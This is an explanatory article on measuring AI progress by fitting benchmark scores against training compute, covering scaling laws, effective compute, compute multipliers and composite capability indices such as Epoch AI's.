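# Relating AI benchmark scores to training compute across model generations

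## Training compute, benchmark scores and effective compute

Researchers often plot language models' benchmark scores against the compute used to train them. The plots help to separate two causes of improvement: developers train newer models with more compute, and better methods and training data let them get more from each unit of it. Analysts usually express the combined gain as growth in *effective compute*, the amount of compute that would have been needed to get the same result with the older methods and data. Forecasts of AI progress and some proposals for regulating AI rely on these figures.

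### Scores and operations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and the maximum is 100%.

Equal gains in percentage accuracy can represent unequal progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first cuts errors about 500-fold, the second by less than half. Benchmarks also become too easy. By Hernandez and Brown's count, systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, a set of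 photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a language benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that systems reach the ceiling of most AI benchmarks within years or even months, so some researchers combine many benchmarks into one composite index.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. For example, Nvidia's A100 processor has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

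Outsiders can estimate the total for a language model from two numbers: its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and the tokens, or fragments of text, that it processes during training. The rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. The rule ignores some smaller amounts of computation, including the part that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For "mixture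 of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the count includes only the parameters that each token uses.

The largest models in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. At the study's default settings, training ran for 250,000 steps, each processing 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. For a model of the largest size, that takes about 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or 1.2 × 10²¹, operations, which is about what six A100s can do in a week at top speed. The training text held only about 23 billion tokens, so a run of this length would go through it between five and six times, and the 131 billion total counts each pass.

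Frontier models in 2026 use far more training compute than the 2020 model in the worked example. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year at no more than 10²⁶ operations. (Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is also the first author of the 2020 study.) 10²⁶ operations is more than 80,000 times the compute of the 2020 model. On a linear axis one metre long and ending at 10²⁶, the 2020 model would sit about a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so 10²⁶ is about five orders of magnitude above the 2020 model.

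A logarithmic scale also suits the way training compute grows. Heim and Koessler estimate that it has grown by a factor of about four a year since 2010, which is a constant 0.6 orders of magnitude a year on a logarithmic axis.

### Pretraining loss and the power law

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a program can guess what comes next in a text, the less it has to store to reproduce that text exactly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on this task as the key to the whole course of AI.

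Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out from its training. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability were always one, the loss would be zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts as well as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss.

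The second stage, post-training, covers everything done to the model after pretraining. Much of it today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan notes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and that it has no effect on pretraining loss. It does affect benchmark scores, because people usually test the finished model.

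So it matters whether a training compute figure covers both pretraining and post-training, and there is no standard method. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If a chart plots the scores of finished models against pretraining compute alone, that improvement will look like a gain in efficiency. The EU's AI Act suggests counting everything, including synthetic data generation. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ also includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a later clarification on social media. The 1% estimate dates from 2024, before reinforcement learning became as important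 as it is now, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to replace it with a firm number.

Loss has one great attraction for researchers, which is that it falls with compute in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that

loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. A relation of this form is a power law. It means that multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion: doubling compute lowers it by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, provided that the researchers chose the best model size for each budget and had enough data. It cannot hold forever, because text is never perfectly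 predictable and the loss must level off somewhere above zero. Later versions of the formula add a constant for this floor. The regularity has an obvious practical use, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) spells out: a developer can estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it.

Benchmark scores follow compute less regularly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks also follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Many researchers have thought such predictions unreliable. The finding applies to models trained in the same way. Training methods differ across developers and years, and an analyst of efficiency wants to measure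 those differences.

### The compute multiplier

On a chart of benchmark score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, models of different sizes that share one training recipe form a rising curve that flattens near the bottom and top of the score range. A better recipe gives a second curve to the left of the first, because it reaches each score with less compute. The horizontal distance between the curves represents the compute multiplier. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to score 60% and the new one needs 10²⁴, the multiplier is 3.

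Real data often show the vertical gap first, meaning the difference in scores at the same training compute. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, although training took about the same compute. Converting that difference into a compute multiplier requires knowing how steeply scores rise with compute under the older recipe. Epoch AI estimates this slope from earlier GPT models, and any error in it carries over to the multiplier. The comparison also includes more than improvements in pretraining. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, part of its lead comes from post-training and from extra computation when answering.

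Effective compute is physical training compute times the multiplier. Suppose a developer's new recipe is 3 times as efficient as last year's, and the developer also raises its training compute from 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Matching the new model with the old recipe would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so physical compute has grown by a factor of 4 and effective compute by a factor of 12.

On a logarithmic axis, the two factors add instead of multiplying. The factor of 4 from compute is 0.60 orders of magnitude and the factor of 3 from better methods is 0.48, which add up to 1.08, or a factor of 12. An analyst could therefore attribute 56% of the gain to more compute and 44% to better methods. Claims about how much of AI progress is due to compute or methods are usually shares calculated this way.

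"Better methods" here means anything that moves the curve to the left. Researchers commonly call this algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI suspects that most of the movement comes from better data, which would make the name misleading.

The arithmetic also assumes that the new curve is the old one shifted sideways. If the new curve is steeper, the distance between the curves grows with compute, and no single multiplier describes the improvement. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A claim that methods have become "3 times as efficient" is therefore incomplete without the older recipe, the test and the amount of compute used for the comparison.

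### Where the idea comes from

The term "effective compute" entered the study of AI progress largely through Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI. They borrowed a method from older branches of computer science, where researchers measure an algorithm by the work it needs to reach a fixed result. For instance, software for one class of optimization problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on unchanged hardware.

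Hernandez and Brown chose as their fixed result the performance of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet test pictures. They trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each had used by the time it matched AlexNet. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 4 passes through the training images where AlexNet had taken 90, and each pass took half as much compute. In all it used 44 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Cheaper hardware would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years at the original pace of Moore's law.

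Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on their measure had grown 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of that growth came from using more compute. They called this the most speculative part of their paper, and it is speculative, because it applies a figure from image classification to very large training runs for systems that mostly played games or processed language. They thought 25 was probably too low, because translation systems had become 61 times as efficient in only three years and because their method can't measure progress made before the first system reaches a given level. For example, nobody knows how much compute the techniques of 2011 would have needed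 to match AlexNet.

The figure of 44 depends on small choices in training and measurement. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30. A small change in how the later models' learning rate declined during training often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues more generally that the result is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. Hernandez and Brown tried one higher threshold, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and got a doubling time of 17 months, which offers limited reassurance.

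### What later work holds fixed

Researchers have since replaced the single threshold with several other kinds of evidence. The most direct is a curve fitted to the scores of many published models on one benchmark. Nearly everything except the benchmark can vary between these models, including developer, data and post-training. Composite indices put models that were never tested on the same benchmark on a common scale.

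Other researchers use loss instead of benchmark scores. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an extended scaling law to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using a fixed set of standard texts to measure loss. Estimates of this kind exclude the effects of post-training by design.

Controlled experiments hold the most factors constant because researchers train the models themselves and change one ingredient at a time. They give the cleanest comparison, but at a small scale. In the main example that Epoch AI discusses, no training run used more than 10¹⁸ operations.

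The newest evidence comes from the companies' own data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, going back to GPT-3.5. The developer and the test are the same for every model, and the test is a body of held-out material from OpenAI's own code. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve in December.

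## Fits of benchmark scores across many published models

Published models provide the most evidence on how benchmark scores relate to training compute. Fitting a curve to their scores costs very little because the developers have already paid for the training, and the data can cover dozens of developers and several orders of magnitude of compute. The drawback is that the models differ in many ways besides compute.

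### The sigmoid and its parameters

The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at low compute, steep in the middle and flat again at high compute. Its most common form is the logistic function:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−s × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ M)))

Here C is training compute. The floor, such as 25% on MMLU, is the score of a model that has learned nothing useful for the test. The ceiling is the score models approach as compute grows, and it may be below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains mistakes. M, the midpoint, is the compute at which a model scores halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

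The steepness, s, describes how quickly scores rise with compute. It is defined through the ratio of a score's distance above the floor to its distance below the ceiling, which is 1 at the midpoint. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this ratio by e^s.

For a hypothetical benchmark with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 10²⁴ operations and a steepness of 1.5 per order of magnitude, the formula gives scores of about 39% at 10²³ operations, 63% at 10²⁴, 86% at 10²⁵ and 96% at 10²⁶. The useful part of the curve, from 10% to 90% of the way from floor to ceiling, spans about 2.9 orders of magnitude of compute.

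Suppose a developer finds a training recipe that is four times as efficient. At 10²⁴ operations, its models score about 78%, which the old recipe would have reached at 4 × 10²⁴. That is a gain of 16 points. At 10²⁶ operations, the same improvement adds only 2 points. When an analyst infers compute from scores, a measurement error of 2 points near the midpoint changes the estimate by about 18%. At 10²⁶, the same error can hide a fourfold gain in efficiency or make one appear where there is none, so saturated scores are nearly useless for inferring compute. Scores close to the floor have the same problem.

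The compute inferred from a score also depends on the assumed ceiling. If the invented benchmark had a true ceiling of 90%, with the other parameters unchanged, a score of 86% would correspond to about seven times as much compute as it does with a ceiling of 100%. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) fixes the floor at the score from random guessing and the ceiling at 100%. Other papers estimate one or both from the data, which works badly before any model has come close to the ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) fitted a sigmoid to MMLU scores, none of which was above 80%, and the curve levelled off there.

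On some tasks, accuracy also stays at the floor for longer than a logistic curve allows. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a "floored" version, in which accuracy is completely flat up to an emergence point and then follows a sigmoid. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the same family of curves, with reinforcement learning compute on the horizontal axis.

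### Why scores follow an S-shape in log compute

Benchmark scores have a minimum and a maximum, so a rising score has to flatten at both ends, and some kind of S-shape is expected. The reason to plot scores against the logarithm of compute is less obvious. The usual explanation is that pretraining loss falls as a power law in compute, and scores rise in an S-shape as the loss falls. A model with high loss fails nearly every question. A moderate improvement in loss then lets it answer many more, and after that few unanswered questions remain.

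Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make this precise by extending an argument that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2023. If the loss is L, the model gets a typical token right with probability e^(−L). Suppose that answering a question takes T tokens, that all of them have to be right, and that the model's chance on each is independent of the others. The probability of a correct answer is then e^(−L) multiplied by itself T times, or e^(−LT). Putting in the power law for the loss, L = A × C^(−α), gives

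accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It is S-shaped like the logistic, but it is steepest 37% of the way up instead of halfway, and then approaches the top slowly.

Real constants give a sense of the scale. Gundlach and colleagues use a published scaling law in which

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The derivation leaves out the constant 1.7, which is the floor of the loss. The remaining loss is about 0.42 at 10²² operations, 0.20 at 10²⁴ and 0.10 at 10²⁶. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.6% at 10²², 13% at 10²⁴, 37% at 10²⁶ and 61% at 10²⁸. When accuracy is close to 100%, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving the errors requires halving the remaining loss. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 times the compute. On the invented logistic benchmark, about three times the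 compute would halve the errors.

The derivation supports an S-shape in log compute but does not determine how steep it is. With this exponent, the Gompertz curve never rises by more than 13 points per order of magnitude of compute, however long the answer, while the invented benchmark rises by up to 28. The derivation also assumes that tokens in an answer are independent, but a mistake in the first line of a calculation usually spoils the rest. It assumes that benchmark answers have the same loss as ordinary text, which they may not. The formula has no floor for guessing, so it describes tasks where the model writes out an answer better than it describes multiple choice. Researchers mostly fit the logistic because it is simple and matches the data about as well as more flexible curves. The choice between the logistic and Gompertz curves matters most near the ceiling, where scores are least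 informative.

### Pooling models from different developers

Most later fits build on Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Owen fitted sigmoids to the scores of publicly available models from different developers as a function of training compute. The scores came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, including its harder subset BBH. Ge and colleagues summarise the result as showing that scores follow a sigmoid and can be predicted, with smaller errors as more models are included in the fit.

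Many developers deliberately train a small model on far more text than would minimize loss for the compute used, because a small model is cheaper to run. Its raw training compute then overstates how well it should perform. To correct for this, Owen restated each model's compute as the smallest amount that would reach the same loss according to a standard scaling law. If a small model took 10²⁴ operations to train, and a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with 5 × 10²³, Owen would plot the smaller figure. This "scaled" compute corrects for that balance but not for better data or a better architecture, because the calculation uses the same scaling law for every model.

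In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a curve predicts later models, using 38 models, six benchmarks and Owen's scaled compute. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted the curve on the first group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and so on. For frontier models, the sigmoid in compute missed by about 12 percentage points (a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). This figure is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models.

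On the invented benchmark, an error of 12 points near the midpoint corresponds to a factor of nearly three in compute, about the same as the 2.8-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume for one year. A pooled fit can therefore give the right order of magnitude for the compute at which a benchmark's scores rise, but its prediction for a single model is too imprecise to show a year's progress in methods.

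The scatter arises mainly because some model families get more capability than others from the same amount of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Within each family, a general capability score computed from several benchmarks rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the lines differed between families.

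Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict stronger models from weaker ones on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning performance seemed to jump at some scale. For two of the tasks, they fitted the curves on 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations and held out 30 larger ones. For the other two, both arithmetic, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores. The jumps turned out to be smooth but steep sigmoids. The general capability score gave much more accurate predictions than compute did, which Ruan and colleagues attributed to compute not being comparable across model families.

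Ge and colleagues showed the same thing by experiment. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources, and changed only the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on BBH and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They conclude that it isn't reasonable to predict scores directly from compute.

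That is a serious objection for someone who wants to forecast a score. An analyst studying efficiency wants to measure these gaps, but pooling models can distort the slope used to convert them into compute. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the pooled curve rises more steeply than the curve for any single recipe, and an analyst who relies on it will attribute gains from better methods to compute. Small, efficient recent models have the opposite effect, making the curve flatter. An analyst can't tell from the pooled data alone which effect is larger.

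### Fitting the upper edge

Another weakness of a curve through the middle of the data is that most published models are modified versions of a few base models, and many of them are not very good. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask a more practical question: what score can a developer expect to reach with a given pretraining budget and competent post-training? They use about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. They plot each model at the pretraining compute of its base model, so hundreds of versions of one base model share a position on the horizontal axis and differ only in score.

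Zhang and colleagues estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, rather than the average. Their fitting method penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. They did not use the highest score at each level because it rises with the number of attempts. If 200 teams modify one base model and five teams modify another, the first will probably have the higher maximum even if the two base models are equally good. A single anomalous score can also set the maximum. One modified version of a Llama model with a billion parameters, which has "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but overfitting to the benchmark or leaked test questions would produce such a result.

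To see whether the boundary moves over time, one study divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others lasted three months each, up to March 2025. The study fitted the curve on one period and checked what share of the next period's models lay above it. If the boundary is stable, about 2% should. The check covers only the range of compute that both periods share, so it tests whether the curve holds for newer models, not whether it extends to larger ones.

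| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Boundary in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Some drift |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Difficult mathematics problems | 54% | Moved up |

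For the four stable benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The share can't exceed 100%, so a curve that is much too high would still pass this test. The result rules out only the possibility that more than 4% of the newer models scored above the old curve. A second measure, which does penalise a curve for being too high, was also stable on these benchmarks.

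The intervals are also short. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, it grows about 1.3-fold in three months, which would raise scores on the invented benchmark by at most 3 points, a shift that is easy to miss. The newly evaluated models are a better test because they include releases up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. Nearly all of them still scored below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Lvl 5.

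Post-training probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. Base models, which have had no post-training, already come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but fall far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, so better post-training can add more on those two. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score the best models with 13 billion parameters can reach has risen since the start of their data from 3% to about 94% on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold the number of parameters fixed but not compute, so part of the rise on both benchmarks may come from training small models on more text.

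Whether scores appear to improve with compute can depend on the benchmark. Among frontier models, including closed ones whose compute outsiders have estimated, scores on a difficult subset of GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Lvl 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not. On an older version of the leaderboard, by the third period, additional compute improved scores little or not at all on every benchmark except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the other benchmarks were too old or that test questions had leaked into training data.

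### The dispute over predictability

Some researchers doubt that benchmark accuracy follows any dependable law. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed explanation of why accuracy is hard to predict. It traces individual questions from the model's raw probabilities to the final score, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

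On a typical benchmark, the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When that probability was compared with those of the listed wrong options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

The correlation with compute weakens because a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options, it answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, at 0.2 per wrong option, but incorrectly when one wrong option has all 0.6. More compute usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it often raises the probability of plausible wrong answers too, by amounts that vary widely between questions. A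 smoother score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation because it still depends on the wrong options.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend. The details of an experiment could change the pattern. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices. The ranking of two training datasets could even reverse when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

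The 39% figure is weaker evidence against sigmoid fits than it first appears. Lourie and colleagues tested whether scores follow a nearly linear function of loss, not whether they follow a sigmoid in compute. They counted a task with a sudden breakthrough as irregular, and gave the sigmoid as an example of a shape that is hard to extrapolate. Some of the failures came from too narrow a range of models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend among models of up to a billion parameters, but a trend emerged among models that covered a wider range of loss. Still, researchers who have only small models face this same difficulty, and Lourie and colleagues are right that they should check for a regular trend before relying on one.

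The best evidence that benchmark scores can be predicted reliably from compute comes from experiments with a fixed training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues, whose power law for accuracy fitted several popular benchmarks, also tested how much the prediction depends on which small runs are included in the fit. Their law, which predicts accuracy directly from compute, stayed accurate across a wide range of choices. Methods that first predicted loss and then converted it into accuracy had larger errors and were more sensitive to which runs were included. Some of the unreliability therefore seems to come from predicting loss first.

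Other researchers still predict accuracy through an intermediate measure, but use one more informative than average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task and trains a neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network did 44% better on average than logistic scaling laws. In an example from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a sigmoid of accuracy against the logarithm of training steps had an error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for a power law based on a better-chosen proxy. These methods are useful for planning a training run but less useful for comparing published models, because outsiders rarely have token-level losses for closed models.

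Outsiders can fix some of these problems by combining results. The simplest problem is sampling noise. Many of the individual subjects in MMLU have only about 100 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 points, compared with half a point on 10,000 questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) found that predictions for a large model tended to be worse on noisier tasks, where a small model's scores fluctuated more between its last few checkpoints. Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps, since tasks that improve suddenly at different levels of compute add up to a gradual curve. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average of dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks.

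When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either option was a serious rival to the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that averaging over many questions does not cancel out these effects. Averaging also does not make different model families equally efficient. A plain average treats all questions alike, even though hard questions distinguish between strong models and easy questions between weak ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore refits the sigmoid with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each model's ability.

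A single number may capture most of the information in a model's benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues found that one general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues split their own benchmark results into separate factors, the upper boundary of the first factor rose clearly with pretraining compute, while the upper boundaries of the next two were almost flat.

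## Converting composite capability scores into compute equivalents

If one number captures most of the information in a model's benchmark scores, an analyst can plot that number against training compute instead of using any single benchmark. The analyst can then express the gap between two models as a ratio of compute, provided they know how much the number rises with additional compute.

### Joining many benchmarks

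A single benchmark cannot compare models across many generations because, as Epoch AI points out, it separates only the models in the middle of its range. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and its weaker predecessor GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

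A set of benchmarks can, if enough models have taken both the older and the newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the same logistic curve that other researchers fit to benchmark scores against compute, but with capability instead of compute on the horizontal axis. Difficulty sets the midpoint and slope sets the steepness, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The equation doesn't include training compute or release date, so the later finding that capability rises with compute is not built into the fit.

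An invented example shows how shared models put two tests on one scale. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models P and Q score 73% and 88% on it, which puts their capabilities at 1 and 2. They score 5% and 27% on a harder test. Only one logistic curve passes through both points, and it has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2. An older model that took only the easy test and scored 50% has a capability of 0, and a newer model that took only the hard test and scored 88% has a capability of 3.5, so the two can be compared. One shared model would not have been enough, because many combinations of slope and difficulty produce the same single score.

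The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and leaves out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but the other scores come from outside sources that did not all test models in the same way. Real scores never fit exactly, so a least-squares algorithm adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

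Benchmark scores alone do not determine the numbers on the capability scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The paper therefore fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 2 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 2.65.

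### The public index

Epoch AI maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. To make the numbers more convenient, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, as its *Methodology* explains.

Epoch AI has kept the same equation but replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The method also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of its capability. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position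 relative to them.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, show why the slope needs its own parameter. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but Epoch AI calculates that a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A rise of 20 percentage points therefore reflects a much larger gain in capability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and a plain average of the two scores would hide the difference.

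### From a capability gap to a compute factor

To bring in compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a straight line:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the compute slope, the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The constant b stands for the quality of the training recipe, meaning the methods and data. A better recipe has a higher b and reaches the same capability with less compute. If two models share a recipe, b cancels out, and the gap between them depends only on their compute:

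compute factor = exp(gap / k)

An analyst can then apply this formula to two models with different recipes, and the result is the growth in effective compute between them.

The conversion depends on the slope k, which has to be estimated from models that share a recipe. In the paper, three families of open models from Meta had enough data for this, namely LLaMA (2023), Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024). Their slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the mean of the unrounded slopes is 0.168. At that mean, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability, and a tenfold increase adds 0.39.

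Fitting one line through all the models with known compute uses far more data but gives a k of 0.22. According to the paper, this is too high because the pooled slope includes some of the gains from better training recipes. Including distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of stronger ones, adds Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a slope of 0.15, and barely changes the mean.

The low figure for Llama 3.1 has no clear explanation, and the paper treats it as more suspect than the other two but reports no strong reason to drop it. Even models in the same family only approximately share a training recipe. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same two trillion tokens, so the smallest model had far more text per parameter than the largest. The small models are therefore somewhat weaker than their compute would allow, which probably makes the measured slope a little too steep.

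Models that set a new record on release improved by about 0.55 units a year. Dividing by the mean slope, k = 0.168, gives 3.27, so effective compute at the frontier was growing by a factor of e^3.27, or about 26, a year. The paper attributes a factor of roughly 6 in this growth to better methods and data. The 95% confidence interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to factors of about 15 to 54 if k is exactly right.

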